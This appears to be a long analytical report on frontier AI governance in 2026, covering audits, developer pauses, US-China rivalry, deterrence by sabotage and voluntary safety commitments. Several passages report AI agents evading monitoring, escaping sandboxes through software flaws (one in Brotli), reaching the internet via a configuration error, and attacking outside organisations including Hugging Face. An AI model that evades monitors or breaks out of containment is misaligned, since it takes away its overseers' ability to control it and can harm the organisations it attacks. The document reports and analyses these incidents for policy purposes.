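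A developer also has little reason to insure against damage beyond what it could be made to pay, unless the law requires it. The United States deals with a similar problem in nuclear power through compulsory insurance, an industry-wide pool and a cap on liability. The cap leaves the largest losses with the public, who would also bear the largest losses from AI.

### Auditors who depend on the company they audit

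Insurers, customers and recruits could make better choices if somebody independent told them how careful each developer was. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Private auditors could make some of those choices instead. A company that hires its own auditor can replace it with a more lenient one, so the auditor needs other clients or a source of income that the company does not control.

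Outside reviewers have already found serious problems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined OpenAI's internal system and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when their findings came out in October.

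METR also spent several weeks inside Anthropic. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter that is very sceptical of the company, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In both cases the public learned something it would otherwise have missed, but the company controlled part of what the reviewers could confirm or publish.

Mowshowitz points out that the major developers already test their models before release and also use outside testers. He doubts that the tests have "teeth", meaning that a bad result would stop a release. He also suspects that any developer could meet a formal requirement for a risk report while leaving out what mattered. Audits now put pressure on developers mainly through the risk of embarrassment, but the market could make a bad result stop a release if large customers refused to buy, or insurers refused to cover,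 a model that had failed its audit.

### Rivals as a check on one another

Even if competition does little to make each developer careful, it may stop any one of them from becoming too powerful. OpenAI wants "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", and opposes a race with a single winner. Altman had explained why in September, warning that a person or company with extraordinarily powerful AI could impose its worldview on everyone else, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In *built for broad benefit*, OpenAI adds that spreading power widely lets more of the world help build a "resilience ecosystem".

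Competition between AI developers can improve safety in several ways. Customers can leave a developer that abuses its position, provided a rival's model is nearly as good. If criminals misuse one model, defenders can use another. Developers can also try different safety methods, so one developer's mistake isn't necessarily repeated by the others.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the resilience argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would rather help society absorb and recover from harm than try to confine powerful AI to a few trusted developers. They argue that confinement concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They would put many defences close to the likely target, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages no matter which model wrote them. They also expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough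 for institutions to adapt.

Much of the argument depends on that expectation. David Sacks holds a similar view, which Albergotti summarizes as gradual improvement in a competitive marketplace. If improvement is gradual, early mistakes are likely to be small and companies can learn from them. But the first serious mistake could be too large to recover from if recursive self-improvement makes progress sudden.

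Competing developers can also protect society from one another's mistakes only if they make different ones. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into outside organisations during security tests. The four companies had separate staff and models but made much the same kind of mistake within a few months, so these incidents give little support to the idea that having more developers spreads the risk.

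OpenAI does not claim that competition is enough, and it wants common safety standards so that more careful developers do not fall behind. This is a significant concession from a company that profits from competition. OpenAI also complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories are working to comparable standards. Its proposal would also suit its own interests, because it would tie the standards partly to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI already uses to track its progress.

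### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, proposes that private companies develop AGI within rules set by their host government. People and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies. He compares this plan with a secret national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and with an international laboratory modelled on CERN. The plan would rely on existing company law and property rights, so it could start sooner than a new international institution.

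Wide ownership of AI companies could also make a race safer. A foreign government that owns part of the leading company has less to fear from the company's success. In terms of Armstrong's model, this would reduce enmity, much as a windfall clause would.

But people can buy shares only if they have money to invest, so most of the gains would go to those who are already wealthy. Foreign shareholders would also have to trust the host government not to take control of the company once its AI became decisive. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, but their possible gains are unlimited, which gives them a reason to accept more danger than the public would.

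Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November was a small step in this direction. It raised $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering, and opened the company's ownership to many more investors. A saver abroad who buys the shares gets a claim on Anthropic's profits but very little influence over how fast it builds AI.

### The unilateral pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused more than once in 2026 while their rivals carried on, which a developer that cared only about finishing first would not do. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

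| What stopped | When | What continued or came next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models close to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments, and cyber evaluations by outside firms | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Claude Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September |
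| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, then brought GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT on 23 November |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | From November until January or later | Smaller experiments continued; Claude Fable 5.2 launched on 9 November |

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. Before resuming training,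 OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found. Even a short pause can therefore produce real safety work, although this one addressed computer security and not the harder question of what the models would do if they got out.

OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Greg Brockman, its president, said the company's wider response to the Hugging Face attack included pausing 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

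Amodei said Anthropic delayed training mainly to gain time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No particular incident prompted the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. The smaller experiments that continue will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic has also held back general release of some newer models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones, though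 research on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial". If a company leads its US rivals by three months, six weeks is almost half of that. A delay also gives up more progress as development speeds up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year before.

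Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. The company set the original date, will decide when the work is good enough to go ahead, and released its products on schedule. But the newsletter also supplies the best evidence that the delay is real. On 26 October, before it sold any shares to the public, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had delayed pretraining "for more than a month" and that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, which gives the public a reason to believe the company but does not let anyone check the dates or the quality of the safety work.

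Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the details. Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, but the rise is weak evidence that they reward caution. The prospectus had already disclosed the delay, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes.

Anthropic may have lost more from a longer delay earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, and it makes his company look good. If he is right, a developer in a close race can accept a serious commercial loss for safety, though this may be easier for a company that is ahead.

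### What rivals did meanwhile

Frontier developers show little sign of restraint in their release schedules. Four of them launched models in the first three days of September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the 1st, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 2nd, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. Altman told CNBC that day that all the companies were speeding up, partly because everyone was back from the summer holidays. Nine days later he agreed with Amodei that they needed to pace frontier development.

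Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. Companies kept releasing models in November, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, a summary of Japanese business news. Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth when it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google released three Gemini 4 models between the 11th and the 18th, and Elon Musk's AI company began a limited trial of Grok 4.8.

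These dates do not prove that rivals took advantage of the pauses, because a model launched in September was usually trained months earlier. A change of pace might not show up in releases until well into 2027. Developers can also delay models without announcing a pause. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, although he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

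There is some evidence that good practices spread, but it is anecdotal. Mowshowitz has found risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google alarming and informative, which counts in the reports' favour. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before each reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities significantly. Altman hopes other companies will build on the idea. Both practices demand less of a company than a delay of several months would.

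The evidence that competition shortens testing is also thin. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Its mostly anonymous sources blamed competitive pressure. Anthropic's handling of Mythos a year later is a counterexample. A proper study would compare how long each developer tested each model with how close its rivals were to a launch. Every developer would have to publish when testing began and ended, including for models it decided not to release.

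## How rivalry between the United States and China affects the pace

US officials and executives often give China as their reason for not slowing down. Some strategists think the rivalry could also make AI development safer. A country with a long lead can take more care over safety. A country that expects sabotage may not attempt a dangerous project, and a government that fears losing control of its own AI may hold back without being forced to. These arguments depend on how far ahead one country is and how much each can see of the other's work.

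### How far China is behind

Estimates of the US lead over China differ partly because they measure different things. The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index and works out how long Chinese models take to match US ones. In January 2026, it put the average delay since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. Amodei's estimate that the US lead is rarely more than six to 12 months is similar, but it is the judgment of an executive who wants tighter chip controls.

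In September 2025, the US government's AI evaluation centre tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against US models on 19 benchmarks. The best US model solved over 20% more of the tasks in software engineering and hacking. Converting this performance gap into a lead in months would require knowing how fast each side was improving. The centre also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the US models. The centre is not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls.

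Public tests also leave out models that developers have not released. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months this year, so for a time the US lead was probably longer than those tests showed.

Many of China's best models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That average includes US models such as Meta's, so it does not measure the gap between the two countries. The lag matters for a slowdown because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so developers everywhere can keep building on it whatever the two governments later agree.

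The gap in computing power looks larger. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China, although the survey covered only 10–20% of the world's total. Epoch had estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. A fivefold advantage would equal about a year of that growth, close to the measured gap in models. Chinese developers could make up some of the difference by using more efficient methods or devoting a larger share of their chips to training.

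### Spending a lead on safety

Supporters of export controls hope to give US developers time to make their models safer. The controls deny Chinese developers the best chips, so those developers would train weaker models, run fewer experiments and fall further behind. US developers could then slow down for a while before China overtook them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why chips are a good target for controls. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which sells training data to developers. The paper cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power put into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. Chips are also easier to control than research ideas because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make.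 Governments could require sellers to get a licence naming each chip and its buyer, and inspectors could check that the buyer still had the chip.

Chips could also report their location by exchanging signals with known landmarks. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres from the landmark. That is accurate enough to identify the country, unless the chip is near a border. Hendrycks and his co-authors would use such measures mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, though one of their examples is a buyer in Singapore who smuggles chips to China.

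As of late November 2026, the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The small number of orders could also mean that the controls are becoming less effective, because a ban does less harm to a country that does not want US chips. Trump has said he would accept selling China no chips at all, but he also told reporters that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", as quoted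 in WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

China could also close much of the gap with the United States at once by stealing an American model's weights, without needing the chips used to train it. It would still need chips to run the model on a large scale and to develop a better one, so export controls on chips would limit the damage.

Even a secure US lead over China may be hard to use for safety work. Suppose the leading US developer is nine months ahead of China but only three months ahead of its closest US rival. If it delays for more than three months, the US rival overtakes it. The other six months of the national lead are available for safety work only if US developers slow down together, so using the full lead requires coordination among them as well as export controls.

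The government would also have to be willing to give up some of the lead. Bessent calls the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. An official who believes this has little reason to let developers give up any of it. The controls also add to the hostility that makes a lead seem necessary. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rules, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

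### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not think either country could use a lead to dominate the other without provoking an attack. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. One state starts a project that could give it lasting dominance, most likely by automating AI research completely.
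2. Its rival fears both possible outcomes. If the project succeeds, the rival will be at the first state's mercy. If the developers lose control of their AI, everyone will be in danger.
3. The rival threatens to disable the project before it is finished.
4. The first state believes the threat, so it either abandons the project or allows inspections to show that it is harmless.

A rival state could begin its sabotage by spying on developers' messages and devices. Hackers or insiders could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. If that was not enough, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

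Hendrycks and colleagues believe that no state could fully protect a large AI project from spying and attack. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies could still recruit its staff, and saboteurs could strike during construction. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation.

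To maintain the arrangement, each side would still have to know which projects the other considered intolerable and how it would respond. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. They think fear of sabotage should give both countries a reason to accept inspections, so that the standoff does not last for decades.

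A forbidden AI project may be hard to recognise, however. Developers are automating their research gradually, with no obvious point at which it becomes fully automated. Anthropic's model already writes most of the company's code. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. A state that acts too early will attack ordinary businesses, but waiting for certainty may leave it too late to stop the project.

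Covert sabotage also makes a poor warning. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that training is so unpredictable that it can disguise an attack. But a victim that blames a software bug learns nothing about its rival's resolve, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it. In November, hackers used AI tools to disrupt Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the Associated Press reported that the authorities had not yet determined who was responsible. The attack on Hugging Face in July had no human attacker, but a government that suffered a similar attack could easily suspect a hostile state.

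Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. Anthropic says it delayed training partly to secure its model weights. Protecting weights from theft may also remove the milder ways of disabling a project. Even successful deterrence would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently.

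Another reason for doubt is that a threat of preventive attack may fail even against a weaker rival. The United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists changes that the theory would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

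### Restraint from fear of losing control

A government could also hold back because it fears its own project. This would not require a treaty or a threat, since a state that loses control of a superintelligence suffers whether or not its rival does.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows why fear of losing control of superintelligence may not be enough to stop a government from building it. In its example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, and it considers every result of that as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because building is the smaller risk. It would hold back if it thought its own risk was 30%, or if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%.

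The reasoning is worse when two governments follow it, because each one's decision to build confirms the other's fear. It also depends on estimates that nobody can check. Officials who want to go ahead can choose a low estimate of their own risk and assume the worst about their rival's intentions.

Gradual development makes restraint even harder. If each of ten generations of models carries a 2% risk of disaster, the total risk is about 18%. But a government that weighs each 2% risk separately against the danger of falling behind may never find a reason to stop.

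Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that competition could push governments to accept risks of 10% or more, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be "dead than Red". Scientists have applied much stricter standards. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and they went ahead only after calculating that the real risk was lower. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that limit.

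Some evidence already suggests that a 10% risk does not stop developers. Amodei and Musk both run frontier companies, although each puts the danger at 10% or higher. Fear has led Anthropic to delay and to ask for rules, which has some value, but the company has not stopped.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman assume the usual reasons for racing are correct and ask what follows. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The case for such a programme depends on the first state with superintelligence gaining a decisive military advantage, great enough to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. It also depends on states understanding this and putting their own survival first.

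If both assumptions are true, a race creates three dangers. The first is war, since a rival facing permanent military inferiority might attack before the project was finished. The second is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, leaving little time to develop methods of control, and an AI that could defeat the world's armies would be hard to stop. The third is that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could dominate their own country as well as others, which could end democracy in the United States even if the project was meant to defend it from China.

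A country racing to build superintelligence can avoid provoking war in only a few ways. Its rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The country might hide its project, but large data centres and their power supplies are hard to conceal. Or the rival might hold off attacking because it expects to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety work. Spying creates a similar problem, because China keeps up if it can steal US research and has more reason to attack if it can't.

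Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, a state gets 10 if both cooperate, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. If q is the probability that the rival will cooperate, cooperating is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Cooperating is better when

10q > 1 + q, which means q > 1/9.

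Each country therefore needs only about 11% confidence in the other, which is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspections could work. If a race seemed much less dangerous, so that joint cooperation was worth 3 instead of 10, the required confidence would rise to 50%.

The payoff for racing alone matters even more. If a government valued it at 12, above the 10 for cooperation, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough to secure cooperation. A government might well value it that highly if it was confident of controlling its superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman would reply that this confidence is least justified when progress is fast enough to give a decisive advantage. That is a strong argument about what governments ought to believe, but governments may still believe otherwise.

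Hendrycks and his co-authors are also sceptical of voluntary agreements. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would collapse. Katzke and Futerman expect countries to comply mainly because they fear a renewed race. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Hendrycks and his co-authors also want inspections eventually and see sabotage as a way to get them.

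A more serious objection comes from the theory of arms control that Katzke and Futerman themselves use. According to this theory, agreements work best when inspectors can tell military projects from civilian ones and when the technology is not widely used in the rest of the economy. Otherwise, inspections reveal either too little to prove compliance or too much for a state to tolerate. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be distinct from ordinary AI. In 2026, however, the companies closest to superintelligence sell earlier versions of the same technology to millions of customers, so an inspector looking for a separate government project would find ordinary commercial data centres.

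The argument is also much weaker if the advantage is not decisive. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, other countries can keep up, and neither a desperate race nor a preventive attack makes much sense. Governments could then compete over chips and products as they do over other technologies, though an accident could still harm everyone.

Other researchers have argued for cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. One of these researchers, Anthony Aguirre, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where many of the most advanced chips are made, more likely to turn into war.

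### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither government has agreed to slow down. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that he resisted curbs when he met President Xi Jinping at the White House that month, while Xi urged safeguards. But officials from the two countries had already begun to talk. On 21 September, the state-run China Daily reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during trade consultations that also covered AI (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue.

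At the White House meeting, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would take place by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

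On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The presidents met for an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. Neither Bessent's remarks the next day nor Trump's press conference mentioned a separate session for officials or an exchange of testing methods. The presidents therefore met the deadline only if their own conversation counts as the promised dialogue.

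That conversation changed Trump's public position. On the day of the meeting, he was still warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". He gave no details or timetable. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not defined a major operation or said how much a person must do to count as involved.

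China's account of the meeting was broader. Global Times, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". China's official plans also call for rapid progress. A 2017 plan aims to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by the same year. These goals concern industry and the use of AI across the economy more than a race to superintelligence, which weakens the claim that the United States must race because China is already racing. But published plans are poor evidence about secret military projects, and DeepSeek says it wants to build AGI.

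The incident channel could be useful even if the countries continue to compete. If a US company's agents accidentally attacked a Chinese network, Washington could quickly tell Beijing it was an accident and reduce the risk of retaliation. The channel would not slow AI development. It also depends on companies telling their governments promptly, which they can't do until they discover an attack, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

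Trump and Xi should have another chance to agree on details at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the talks.

### Britain's attempt to bring in the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit. Andy Burnham had pitched the country as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement as early as September, Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). His Manchester Compact aims for international agreement on which risks are acceptable while companies develop and use AI, according to *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The compact would not stop AI development.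 Britain's AI Security Institute also plans to publish proposed safety standards for discussion in Miami and to help other countries test models independently of their developers.

Burnham needs both Washington and Beijing to agree, since most frontier developers are in one country or the other. Officials expect him to avoid any substantive move in Miami and begin private talks instead, according to a Politico analysis relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. One senior figure described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing", the name for the countries that have spent nearly two years preparing postwar security arrangements for Ukraine. A coalition without the United States and China could share testing expertise and set conditions for selling AI in its members' markets, but it could not directly limit what developers train in those two countries.

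The compact is still only a British proposal. Burnham wants the G20 to sign it in November 2027, but he has warned that waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

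## Voluntary commitments by developers

Governments are still debating limits on frontier AI, and most of the current limits are ones that developers have set for themselves. Since 2023, developers have made three main sets of voluntary commitments to governments, and several have also published their own safety policies. A company that breaks a commitment usually faces no fine, and many commitments are worded so loosely that outsiders can't tell whether they have been broken. Commitments can still change what a company does, and they sometimes become law.

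### How a promise without a penalty can work

In the stag hunt described earlier, with a 20% risk of disaster, developer A should pause if it is more than 44% sure that B will pause too. Suppose A is only 30% sure. If B would promise to pause whatever it intended, A learns nothing from the promise and keeps building. Now suppose that a developer planning to build would make the same promise only half the time, because it fears a scandal if anyone finds out. Once B promises, the probability that it is sincere becomes

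0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%

which is just enough for A to pause. No court punishes a false promise in this example. The promise works because the risk of exposure puts off some of the developers who would otherwise lie.

Employees, journalists and investors create that risk. An engineer who joined a company because of its safety policy can quote the policy to managers, or to a reporter after resigning. Campaigners can compare a company's conduct with its own words. There is some evidence for this from older technology companies, which the non-profit Ranking Digital Rights has scored on users' rights since 2015. A researcher who examined its 2018 index and interviewed companies and campaign groups found that the scores gave campaigners clear, newsworthy material, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

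Several frontier developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily when California passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law made this a legal duty for the largest developers, which must publish a framework and follow it or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still change its framework, and even weaken it, without penalty if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

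Voluntary commitments can also delay legislation, which companies have an interest in doing, because a government that opposes regulation can cite the commitments as a reason to wait. Berkowitz suggested in September that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

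- test their models for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- study the risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

None of the promises concerned the pace of development.

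To measure compliance, Wang and her co-authors turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

| Company | Score |
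|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. This does not mean that the companies broke 47% of their promises. Except in the commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish what they did, so a company with excellent but secret security gets the same score as one with none. This matters most for model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit only the lower figure.)

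Other scores are generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for the promise about AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The researchers gave credit for any real step in the right direction because the White House had never defined what "protecting children" required.

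Companies best kept the promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee stealing model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the US government, through the body that tested their models.

It is hard to tell whether the promises caused any of this. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%. The first group had only two more months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that its members were already doing more of what they promised. The researchers proposed that signatories report after six months on what they had done, partly to show what had changed because of the commitments. The White House had set up no such check.

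The first version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company could have released a slightly weaker model without breaking its commitments. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework describing what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI but not DeepSeek. Each company set its own limit, so one with a high tolerance for risk could comply without changing how it developed or released models.

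The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025. By the end of that year, 12 of the 20 companies that had eventually signed had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Publishing a framework is only the first step, because outsiders also need to know whether the company follows it.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its voluntary commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March but published details of the safety tests only weeks later. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments. These were in writing, but they gave the parliamentarians nobody to appeal to.

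The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers much more than the Seoul promises. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or lower. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that exceeds human abilities. The institute's campaign for a ban on such AI may have influenced what it chose to grade.

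### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the template for much of what companies promised in Seoul. The first version, published in September 2023, set capability thresholds. A developer must have adequate safeguards before it trains or releases a model that exceeds one of these thresholds. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei compared the system to the safety levels of biology laboratories. A model at the third level could help an unskilled person do work on biological weapons that normally requires a doctorate in virology. The number of people able to cause such harm could rise from tens of thousands to tens of millions. Anthropic would therefore have to protect the model against theft and stop it from giving such help. If the company could not prepare these safeguards in time, it would pause training.

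OpenAI published its own policy three months after Anthropic, but Google DeepMind took eight months and Meta more than a year, so Amodei was too generous when he told the Council that other companies had all followed within a few months. He also said, in early 2025, that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well", but the company had not yet given up much to keep them.

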